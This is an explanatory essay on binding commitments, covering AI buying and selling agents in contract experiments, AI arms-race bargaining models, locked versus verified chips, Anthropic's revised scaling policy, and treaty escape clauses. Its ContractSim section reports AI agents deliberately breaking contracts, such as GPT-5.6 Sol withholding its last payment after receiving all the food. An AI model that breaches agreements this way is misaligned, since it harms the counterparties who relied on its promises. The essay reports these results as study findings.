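Yao and colleagues tested whether contracts that work between people also work between AI agents that buy and sell for companies. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the investment game in 96 business scenarios, and told each agent to maximize its own company's profit. Each model played both roles against the other, and Sol also played against itself.

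All 288 sellers with a locked option adapted the product, but none did so with a renegotiable option or without a contract. Every buyer refused to sign the automatic sale. One Opus seller with a renegotiable option expected the buyer to let the option lapse and offer about 0, and concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

The researchers also tried a version with no contract, in which the instructions mentioned $15,000 as a common but non-binding price. If a number alone could create a sense of entitlement, it might have shown up here, but no seller adapted in this version either.

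These games could not show whether the sellers' pessimism was justified, because without a locked option no buyer saw an adapted unit. Yao and colleagues therefore gave new buyer agents the same instructions and told them that the seller had already adapted. None offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000. To check whether the earlier exchange made a difference, the researchers then let buyers continue from the start of their own games. Sol's offers stayed at 0 or 1. Opus offered at least the cost of adapting in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with a renegotiable option. The numbers are small, but the pattern is the opposite of the human results, in which the option helped.

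All 768 seller agents accepted when the researchers told them that they had adapted the unit and that the buyer was offering either 1 or half the cost of adapting. The protection in a renegotiable option depends on someone being willing to lose money by refusing, so a human sense of entitlement should have led to some refusals here. There was a weak sign of entitlement when refusing cost nothing. In games that didn't ask for written reasons, Opus sellers turned down 21 of 65 offers of exactly 0 under the renegotiable option, compared with 2 of 96 without a contract. The difference disappeared in games that asked for written reasons.

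### Were the agents only following instructions?

An agent might behave like a textbook trader only because it was told to maximize profit. Yao and colleagues removed that instruction, and the sellers' decisions didn't change. They also described the deal in plain business language without payoff formulas, left out the sentence saying the deal was a one-off, stopped asking for reasons, had the agents act through software tools, and added a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across all these versions, 5,194 sellers had to decide whether to adapt without a locked option. Two adapted, and both lost money. One of them, a DeepSeek seller, had expected the buyer to pay the full 22 but was offered 1 and accepted it.

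The agents might also have recalled from economics texts that an option protects investment, rather than working out their own profit. To check this, the researchers changed the numbers so that adapting under a locked option would lower the seller's profit. In one case, the unit was worth 17 to the buyer without adaptation, the option price was 21, and adapting cost 30. Adapting would secure the sale, but the seller would lose 9. Of the 185 sellers that faced a choice of this kind, 184 declined to adapt.

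In the last test, the seller rather than the buyer named the final price. The earlier analysis suggested that a renegotiable option could be worse than no contract in this case, and for these agents it was. All 192 sellers without a contract adapted the unit and charged 21 or 22. None of the 192 sellers with a renegotiable option adapted it; they waited for the option to lapse and sold the ordinary unit for 9 or 10. Signing the contract therefore cost each pair 4, the whole gain from adapting.

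The agents' numbers match those of people, but the comparison is loose because Hoppe and Schmitz's subjects took part in a separate study, with their own money at stake and a different interface. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and the side that named the price made a single offer, so they couldn't haggle or make promises. Even without the instruction about profit, each agent acted as a company's sales or procurement agent. Leaving out the sentence about a one-off deal also didn't give the agents repeated dealings, in which a buyer that cheats may later find no supplier. The results are strong evidence about one-off deals with clear rules, but provide little evidence about long relationships.

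### A catering contract in plain English

*ContractSim*, a test suite published in August 2026, covers some of what the investment game leaves out. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then tested how agents carry out such contracts over 11 weeks. The customer pays in one week and the caterer cooks and delivers in the next. Ingredient prices vary, food spoils, and some of what the caterer orders never arrives, but only the caterer sees these problems.

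Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every combination, under six sets of conditions. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. With little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings made contracts that benefited both sides on average. Under the two sets of conditions with high uncertainty, only three pairings did so in one and seven in the other. Overall, about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal, even if both kept their promises. A simple haggling program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better than the models.

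Part of the trouble was that the agents hardly ever wrote terms for things going wrong. They could have agreed that the caterer might replace a missing pizza with two portions of pasta, make up a shortfall the following week, or take a lower payment. Such terms take an AI agent almost no effort to write, so Thompson's account of drafting costs doesn't explain why they were missing. When the researchers told the agents to include them, they did, but the contracts became hardly more complete or easier to keep, so the agents evidently found it harder to work out which terms would help than to write them.

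Sajja and colleagues tested whether agents keep their promises by giving them ready-made contracts and pairing each with a program that complied as long as its partner did. How often the agents broke the contract first depended on the model and its role, ranging from 16% of games for Gemini as a caterer to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. Sol typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the food. It ended up only about 6% better off than a customer that honoured the contract.

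The agents broke contracts about as often when they could almost certainly have kept them as when the terms were much harder, so difficult terms were not the main cause of the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% for caterers, who could run out of ingredients.

The agents broke contracts much less often when they were instructed not to breach first or were told about incentives such as future dealings with the same partner. Breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The lower figure is about the best one can expect, since a caterer program designed to comply also fell short in 2.8% of games through bad luck. But with both kinds of guidance, customers lost most of what they had gained by cheating, and caterers ended up with much less than the program designed to comply.

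*ContractSim* has limitations too. Its agents couldn't renegotiate or even talk after signing, so a caterer with a spoiled delivery couldn't ask for another week. It also used older models than Yao and colleagues' study did.

### Contracts without goodwill

Many loose contracts between people work because people can take offence. A buyer may pay a fair price voluntarily out of generosity, or only out of fear that the seller will otherwise refuse to deal or do a poor job. Either way, the seller can invest with some confidence. A company that leaves its purchasing to a profit-maximizing agent can't rely on this if its supplier also uses one. Yao and colleagues' evidence suggests that a renegotiable option that leads two-thirds of human sellers to invest may lead none of the agents to do so.

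One reason people agree on rigid terms, such as a fixed price, is to avoid resentment. If AI agents don't resent a low price, they lose less by leaving the price open, although none of these studies tested whether an agent would spoil its work out of spite. However, hold-up and non-payment are greater dangers between agents than between people. Automatic enforcement deals well with non-payment. If the customer's money had been in escrow, with a program to release it on delivery, Sol could not have withheld the last payment.

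Companies could instead tell their agents to be decent, since a sentence or two made such a difference in *ContractSim*. But each company does better if the other's agent is decent and its own is not. A supplier usually can't see a customer's instructions to its agent, and the customer can change them after signing. A promise to use a decent agent therefore needs enforcing like any other, unless the two companies trade often enough to punish each other for breaking it.

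Locking everything would also be a mistake, because the agents in *ContractSim* were poor at foreseeing trouble. Strict automated enforcement of their catering contracts would have stopped the cheating, but it would also have held some agents to deals that were worse than no deal. One answer is to automate the payments and let the companies' managers agree on changes. That brings back the risk of hold-up, but people would do the bargaining, and most sellers in Hoppe and Schmitz's laboratory were willing to take that risk.

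## Why might binding commitments matter more when AI moves fast?

A caterer whose customer doesn't pay loses some money and can look for another customer, but a state that relies on a rival's promise may not get a second chance, because the rival may be too strong to resist by the time it breaks the promise. Political scientists have long studied this danger as a cause of war. The danger is greater when power shifts faster, so people who expect rapid progress in AI often conclude that states will need firmer commitments than ordinary treaties provide.

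### A promise from a state that is getting stronger

War is so destructive that two states should normally be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is that no court or police force can make states keep a settlement, so one of them may have good reason to break it later, and the other knows this. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several versions of this problem to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

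Suppose two states must divide something worth 100 today and another 100 tomorrow. One is strong today but declining. If it fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning everything on both days, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 20. Fighting is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining state and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to its rising rival.

The rising state wants peace and can offer the declining state all of today's 100. But by tomorrow the rising state will be strong enough to take everything without a fight, and it can't credibly promise not to. The declining state gets at most 100 by waiting, so it attacks.

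Now suppose the rising state can lock in a promise to hand over 30 tomorrow. If the declining state keeps the peace, it gets 130 and the rising state gets 70, so both do better than in a war. Any locked payment between 20 and 60 would leave both better off than war, so the rising state gains from being unable to break its promise.

Neither state in this story is mistaken about the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army, and Russia might have liked to reassure them by promising restraint in the Balkans. The promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing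 to risk a war, not that it produced the war by itself.

Whether there is a war depends heavily on how fast the declining state loses power. If it still had an even chance of winning a war tomorrow, fighting over tomorrow's 100 would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to it. The rising state would have to leave it at least that much, and the peace would hold without any lock. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. In the original example, the surplus is 200 − 120 − 40 = 40. The amount the rising state can secure jumps overnight from 40 to 100, and this shift of 60 exceeds the surplus, so there is a war.

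A lead in AI could produce a shift of this kind. Aarne and Petrie note that AI systems help develop better ones, so a small advantage might grow until nobody else can catch up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant before one state develops superintelligence.

A deliberate war to stop a rival's AI project is much less likely than the example suggests. If fighting did more than 40 worth of damage to the declining state, it would be better off taking the 100 and accepting its decline, and a war between nuclear powers would do vastly more damage than that. The problem remains because a state can sabotage data centres with much less damage to itself than a war would bring. It may also act early if it expects AI to undermine its nuclear deterrent, for instance through much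 better missile defence.

In AI, a state could make a locked promise by sharing technology. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, and that in classical European diplomacy a state that gained territory sometimes let its neighbours make gains too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state could place a copy of its model on a rival's locked chips. The rival could use the model privately and the leader couldn't take it back, but the rival couldn't extract the model or remove its safeguards. They also suggest letting each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing power, which would give the weaker side something to bargain with.

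A state that expects to fall behind should ask for such terms early, while it still has military and economic leverage. The leader would rather promise only that its AI won't threaten anyone's sovereignty. The leader would give up much less that way, but verifying the promise could mean monitoring a country's entire research system.

### When does breaking an AI agreement pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a small model to work out when two rival blocs would keep an agreement on AI. The agreement preserves the current balance of power, and keeping it is worth 1 to each bloc. U(W) is the value of winning an AI race outright, measured on the same scale. P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the probability that a bloc wins the race if it is the first to defect, meaning to break the agreement.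 Catastrophe and defeat both count as 0. Neither bloc gains by defecting as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In the paper's main case, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, the agreement holds if P(W|D), the probability that a bloc wins if it defects, is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A bloc would need odds of winning of almost three to one before cheating became attractive.

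The risk figure has some support from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie use a higher number because they expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous and because they also count lesser catastrophes. The value of winning is closer to a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, and the risk of catastrophe would have to be one in three to bring the threshold back to 0.75.

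The inequality implies that even a bloc that is sure to win won't cheat if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one-third in the main case. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U(W), or two-thirds, which doesn't follow from their formula.) They concede that the conclusion is unrealistic, because a bloc with a very large lead could slow down and make its own project safer.

The assumption about defeat is more troubling. Most governments would rather lose to a human rival than see everyone destroyed, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the main case drops from 0.74 to 0.61. The agreement can survive, but only if cheating is detected much more quickly.

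Even when the condition holds, the agreement works only if each bloc trusts the other to keep it. Suppose P(W|D) is 0.7. A bloc that keeps its word while the other cheats can expect 1.35 × 0.3, or about 0.4. If both race from the start with equal chances, each can expect about 0.68. A bloc that strongly suspects its rival will cheat will therefore start racing at once, although both would be better off if they kept the agreement.

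A bloc that is already ahead is also harder to recruit. If it has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement and values winning at 1.5, it will join only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%. The weaker bloc could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive.

The speed of AI progress affects the model mainly through P(W|D). If progress doubles in pace, three months of secret cheating produce as large a lead as six months did before. Inspectors would have to catch cheating twice as fast to keep P(W|D) the same.

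### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two kinds of agreement:

| | Verification-based | Ruleset-based |
|---|---|---|
| What the chips do | Prove what their owners have computed | Refuse forbidden computations |
| How a state can break out | It stops complying | It breaks the locks or builds unlocked chips |
| How its rival can respond | It stops complying too | It has to free its own chips first |
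| Main danger | Sudden collapse into a race | One side escapes while the other remains locked |

A ruleset stays in force until the approvers change it, so no government can quit the agreement overnight. A government that makes its own chips could start producing unlocked ones, but others would have time to react. Under a verification-based agreement, by contrast, both sides hold large numbers of unrestricted chips and can put them all to forbidden uses at once if trust breaks down. Aarne and Petrie fear that the resulting race would be unusually fast and dangerous.

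They nevertheless think verification is likely to be more stable in most cases, provided it addresses the risks that led to the agreement. Under verification, a state that discovers its rival cheating can respond immediately, so the cheat gains little and P(W|D) stays close to 0.5. Under a ruleset, a state might secretly search for a flaw that unlocks its chips by the thousand. Once it used the flaw, its rival would still be obeying the rules, and the cheat could refuse to sign the update that would release the rival's chips.

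Suppose that cheating gives a 55% chance of winning under verification, and that exploiting a flaw in the locks gives a 90% chance under a ruleset. With the values from the main case, cheating under verification has an expected value of 1.35 × 0.55 = 0.74, so neither side does it. Under a ruleset, a state that has found a flaw can expect 1.35 × 0.9 = 1.2, so it cheats, while a state that hasn't found one can't cheat on its locked chips. The comparison therefore depends on how likely someone is to find a flaw, and rivals may disagree about that. Aarne and Petrie say that the mere possibility of someone finding one could make a ruleset unacceptable to important states.

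A ruleset is the better choice if a short burst of cheating could cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage before anyone responded. With verification in near-real time, the cheating might have to do this within hours, and in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie didn't find it very plausible that it could. Cheaters have more time if they use a secret data centre that sends no reports.

Their judgement also assumes that the two blocs remain roughly equal while the agreement lasts, which isn't true for Fearon's declining state. Its rival may obey every rule and still pull ahead, since a cap on computing power doesn't stop anyone from discovering better training methods. A state with more chips can use more AI systems for that research. Once the rival is far ahead, the declining state can threaten to leave the agreement, but it would lose the race that followed.

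Immediate retaliation therefore keeps an agreement stable only between states of nearly equal power. A state that expects to fall behind has more reason to want a ruleset, because changing the rules would still require its signature however weak it became. This protection is also temporary, lasting about as long as the stronger state would need to replace its locked chips.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

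AI companies have made safety promises that no treaty or locked chip enforces. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarizes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

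Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Jared Kaplan told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

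An outside estimate lends this some support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a worldwide halt, yet they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A single American company also has domestic rivals, so if it paused alone, a competitor would probably catch up sooner.

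The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite gave a further reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old promise had begun to distort how the company assessed its own models. The higher levels seemed to require security against state-backed thieves, which Anthropic couldn't achieve in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had reached such a level would have been extremely damaging to the company, which created enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. The employee felt this pressure but doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

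The evidence was also too unclear to persuade anyone else to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The post argues that a company that pauses on such evidence is likely to seem to be raising a false alarm.

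Critics replied that a promise is most useful when keeping it has become inconvenient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was replacing hard barriers with arguments that it judged reasonable itself, though he preferred that it retreat openly rather than break the promise silently later. Chris Painter, director of METR, liked the new policy's emphasis on public risk reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a fixed line, a company can justify one small step after another. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety signed a harsher statement, which it published in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

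Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at the frontier can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until it has matched them. These terms address the worry about being the only one to stop. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy, and in a follow-up post Mowshowitz summed up the commitment as safety when Anthropic is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again". Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, often with little information about its competitors.

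Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company was also delaying training. Amodei has called for a slowdown of AI development, CBS News reported.

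A company can pause without having promised to, which counts against the view that Anthropic gave up on restraint when it dropped its promise. Competitors still can't rely on a pause that Anthropic may end whenever it likes. They had little reason to rely on the old promise either, since Anthropic could always revise it and had asked for nothing in return. In the two-period example, the locked payment works because the other state gives up its attack in exchange. Anthropic's experience is a warning about promises that bind only one side, but it is weak evidence about commitments that bind every competitor at once, which nobody has tried.

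### Does speed favour binding?

Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because new capabilities may arrive unexpectedly. Inspections every six months might be frequent enough or far too infrequent. They therefore want chips that prevent violations instead of only recording them. They also want the rules to be easy to update, which is harder to combine with a firm commitment.

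Rapid progress also makes terms go out of date, and not only compute caps. Anthropic's first policy set a threshold for stronger protections on models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The company withdrew it thirteen months later, in October 2024, because it had decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't call for those protections. If a chip had been enforcing the original threshold, the protections would still have been mandatory after that decision.

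Anthropic has since revised the policy more often. It issued five versions in the 29 months up to February 2026 and lists four more by 8 July, about one every five weeks. Some of these changes may be minor, and a company that answers only to itself may also revise its rules because they have become inconvenient. But two rival governments would struggle to renegotiate a treaty every five weeks, even if every change were sensible.

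Suppose it takes three months to detect a breach and respond, and a year to agree on new terms. A party that cheats gains three months of progress if the commitment isn't binding, but if it is, both sides may have to live with rules that are a year out of date. If AI moves twice as fast, the cheat's gain doubles, but so does the gap between the rules and the technology. The parties therefore can't tell from speed alone which problem to worry about more.

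The case for binding commitments is stronger when a breach could permanently decide the AI race. If a rule forbids too much, the parties lose some useful research but can correct the rule later, whereas a party that loses the race may have no chance to recover. But a rule that forbids too little can allow an irreversible disaster while both governments believe it protects them, and making that rule more binding would only make it harder to fix.

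How long a binding commitment stays useful therefore depends on what the parties lock in. In the two-period example, the declining state needed a guaranteed payment of 30 out of tomorrow's 100, and it didn't need to know how its rival would use its new strength. A guaranteed share is likely to stay useful longer than a limit on the number of operations in a training run. For AI, that share might be permanent access to the leader's best model, though the leader could hide a better one.

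A guaranteed say in future rules should last even longer, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the technology will do. But a government that must sign every change can demand something in return, and it can demand the most when the other side urgently needs a change.

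## When should a party be able to suspend or leave an agreement?

The parties can weaken that bargaining power by agreeing in advance when one of them may act without the other's signature. An escape clause lets a party suspend its obligations or leave the agreement under stated conditions, often by giving something up in return. Laurence Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* explains why such clauses are hard to write. If escape is too easy, governments will use it whenever the agreement becomes inconvenient, but if it is too hard, they may refuse to sign, or sign and then break the agreement when it proves more burdensome than they expected.

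### A central bank that the government can overrule

Economists studied this trade-off in central banking. A government that sets interest rates itself is tempted to create surprise inflation, because that raises employment for a while. Firms and workers learn to expect it and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets higher inflation with no gain in employment. One remedy is to give the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. But that banker will do too little for employment after a severe shock, such as a jump in the price of oil.

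In a model published in 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann let the government overrule the central banker at some loss to itself. Suppose that loss is 5. After a mild shock, the banker's policy is only 3 worse for the government than its own choice, so the government accepts it. After a severe shock, the difference would be 12, and the banker knows that the government would step in. The banker therefore adjusts the policy just enough to reduce the difference to 5. The government never has to use its power in the model, but the power makes the banker flexible in a crisis. The British Treasury has had a similar power over the Bank of England since 1998, for "extreme economic circumstances", and did not use it in the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic.

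A right to leave could affect an approver in the same way. A government that refused to sign an urgently needed update, or asked too much for its signature, would risk losing the whole agreement, so it would probably settle for less.

### A price for temporary breach

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) apply similar reasoning to treaties. Almost all trade agreements let a government raise a barrier again in some circumstances, such as when a surge of imports threatens an industry. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that did this had to compensate its partners, typically by lowering some other barrier, or accept equivalent barriers against its own exports.

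In Rosendorff and Milner's model, each of two governments learns in every period how much it would gain by protecting its own firms. It can then comply with the agreement, pay a set price to protect them for one period, or break the agreement, which ends cooperation for good. Suppose the future benefits of staying in the agreement are worth 30. If the price is 10, a government that would gain 4 from protection complies, while one that would gain 25 pays, protects its firms, and returns to the rules in the next period. If the price is 50, a government that would gain 40 breaks the agreement instead of paying. If the price is 1, governments pay it so often that the agreement achieves little.

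In both Lohmann's model and this one, a rule should stay in force during ordinary shocks and be set aside during large ones. The price of setting it aside separates the two cases even when only the government can tell how large a shock is, because a government will pay it only under heavy pressure.

No court has to collect the price of suspending an agreement. A government pays so that its partners will keep cooperating, and an international organization only has to confirm the payment and tell the others. But this works only while the price is below the value of staying in the agreement. The price has to be lower for governments that care less about the future, and a government that thinks it could win an AI race this year may not care about the agreement's future at all.

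Escape clauses also make agreements easier to reach. Rosendorff and Milner cite Fearon's 1998 argument that governments bargain harder over the terms of an agreement they expect to last, since they will be bound by them for longer. A cap that nobody could ever suspend would give both governments a strong reason to hold out for better terms.

### What should it cost to suspend the compute cap?

Suppose an ordinary year under the two governments' cap is worth 10 to them together. In one year out of ten, there is an emergency that the ruleset doesn't cover, such as the faulty update that shuts down hospital scanners. If the chips keep enforcing the rule, the government with the emergency loses 40. A year in which the cap is suspended is worth 0.

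If nobody can suspend the cap, the two governments can expect

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 a year.

Now let either government suspend the cap by declaring an emergency. Real emergencies no longer cost 40, but there is a chance *q* that in an ordinary year one of them makes a false claim so that it can train a larger model. The expected value is

0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 9(1 − *q*),

which is more than 5 if *q* is below 4/9. The governments could put up with a false claim in four ordinary years out of ten and still do better than with no escape at all. This assumes that a false claim only wastes the year. If it let one side win the race, the loss could be far greater.

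The alternative is to charge for suspension. If a government must forfeit a deposit of 10 to suspend, and this deters every false claim, the two parties can expect 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

| Rule for suspending the cap | Expected value per year |
|---|---|
| Never | 5 |
| Free, with no false claims | 9 |
| Free, with false claims in half of ordinary years | 4.5 |
| At a price of 10, with no false claims | 8 |

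Charging for suspension is better than allowing it for free if governments would otherwise make false claims in more than one ordinary year in nine. This calculation assumes the deposit is lost to both governments. If it went to the other government, the two together would lose nothing, but the other government would profit from its partner's emergencies and have less reason to help end them.

The price of suspending has to be higher than what a government gains from a false claim of emergency and lower than the 40 that a real suspension saves. If a false claim is worth 25, a price just above 25 still leaves the governments with about 6.5 a year. If a false claim is worth 60, a price of 61 would stop false claims, but it would also deter a government with a real emergency, which would rather lose 40 than pay 61. No single price works in that case, so somebody has to verify the emergency.

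The check can be imperfect, and it can sometimes come afterwards. Suppose the deposit is 100 and inspectors return it if they accept the claim. They accept 80% of genuine claims, so a government with a real emergency expects to lose 20, less than the 40 it saves. They also accept 30% of false claims, so a cheat expects to lose 70, more than the 60 it gains. The agreement is then worth 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 a year.

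A deposit won't deter a false claim that could bring a decisive lead in AI, because losing the money wouldn't matter to the winner. The inspectors would have to check such a claim before anyone lifted the cap. The parties can also reduce the temptation to cheat by keeping suspensions narrow. A cheat gains much less from suspending one faulty rule on hospital chips for three days than from suspending the cap for a year.

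### From compensation to proof

Trade negotiators first relied on making governments compensate others for using an escape clause, then moved towards verifying that its use was justified. GATT members used the main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Rosendorff and Milner's theory depends on compensation, but Helfer, citing research by Krzysztof Pelc, reports that compensation and retaliation faded to a trivial role. Governments instead had to show that they met certain criteria, and other members could challenge their claims.

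The United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in March 2002. Other countries challenged them before the World Trade Organization and won, and the tariffs ended in December 2003. American steelmakers had about twenty months of protection, and the ruling didn't require the United States to pay compensation for it. Trading partners can tolerate that delay. Rivals in AI probably couldn't, because a government that trained a better model during those months would still have the model, and know how to build it, after the ruling.

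Verification is also harder when the facts are private. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study agreements in which each government knows the political pressure it faces but the others don't. In the cap example, some emergencies would be public, since foreign doctors could confirm within hours that the scanners had stopped. But a government's claim that an outsider was about to take the lead might rest on a spy's report, which it would refuse to show and its rival would have good reason to doubt.

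### How long must a state wait before it leaves?

Arms control treaties tend to deal with emergencies by letting a state leave after giving notice, rather than letting it temporarily suspend its obligations. Rosendorff and Milner say that the Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty agreements lack the temporary escape clauses that trade treaties have.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) provides the broadest evidence on exit terms, from a random sample of 142 treaties. About 60% of the treaties had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most clauses required notice, usually of six or twelve months, and some also barred anyone from leaving during an initial period. Helfer reports these figures in *Terminating Treaties*, a survey of the law.

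Koremenos and Nau found that notice periods are longer in treaties with an enforcement problem, where each state would like to cheat while the others comply. Notice gives the others time to react, and the departing state must keep obeying the rules until the notice period ends. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) adds that long notice can make states more willing to join, because they have less reason to fear a partner's sudden exit. Koremenos and Nau also found that waiting periods are longer in treaties with a commitment problem, where a government fears that it or its successor will later be tempted to abandon a policy it now thinks is right.

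The Paris Agreement on climate change has both a three-year waiting period and a one-year notice period for withdrawal. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020. The country rejoined about three months later under a new president and has since left again.

Many investment treaties go further and protect investments that foreigners have already made for another ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025) studies why these treaties differ in how long they bind a state that has decided to leave. The long protection guards against hold-up, since a company that has built a power station can't move it when the host government changes its mind. An AI agreement could include similar protection. If one state dismantles a training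 project in return for access to its rival's model, that access should continue for some years after the rival withdraws.

States also use exit to bargain. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to press for changes, and later rejoined both. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, analyses how the cost of leaving affects the concessions that states make to a rising power. An exit clause written for emergencies can therefore also help a state that only wants better terms.

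Governments don't often leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, involving only 191 of 5,416 treaties. This is mildly reassuring, though few of those treaties restricted anything as valuable as a lead in AI might be.

### Finke's plan for ending a cap on AI

Most people who propose a cap on AI training want it to end or loosen once AI development is safe enough, but few have said how to decide when it is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, addresses this question for a hypothetical cap on training compute signed by the NATO countries and China. The proposal builds on the cap designed by Scher and colleagues and assumes that no locked chips enforce the agreement, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

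Finke looked at eight precedents. Four concern nuclear weapons or defences against them: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The others are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 (which limited warships), the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. Some had a fixed term, and all let states leave in some way. None set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

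Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria. Accuracy, the most important, is whether a condition captures the real level of risk, even when companies are trying to meet it on paper or somebody wants to keep the cap for other reasons. Next comes sovereignty, meaning that a state whose view of AI changes still has a plausible way out. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, and precedent is whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. Finke's ratings are openly qualitative:

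| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
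| Leave it to a later decision | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with more powerful AI. It is the only condition with high accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A council of experts could decide, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the council. The parties could instead list technical problems that researchers must solve first, such as fully explaining a powerful model's outputs or building one that determined testers can't trick into producing harmful material.

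The medium rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke concedes that a period without incidents under the cap is weak evidence about what would happen without it, and that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers who expected the cap to expire could spend its final months preparing for a rush.

Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions for relaxing the cap after the agreement begins. The parties would set up an organization at the start to propose conditions, and they would have five years to agree on them. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal is modeled on the ozone convention of 1985, which committed states mainly to research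 and led to binding limits two years later. Finke would instead put the limits in force from the start, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

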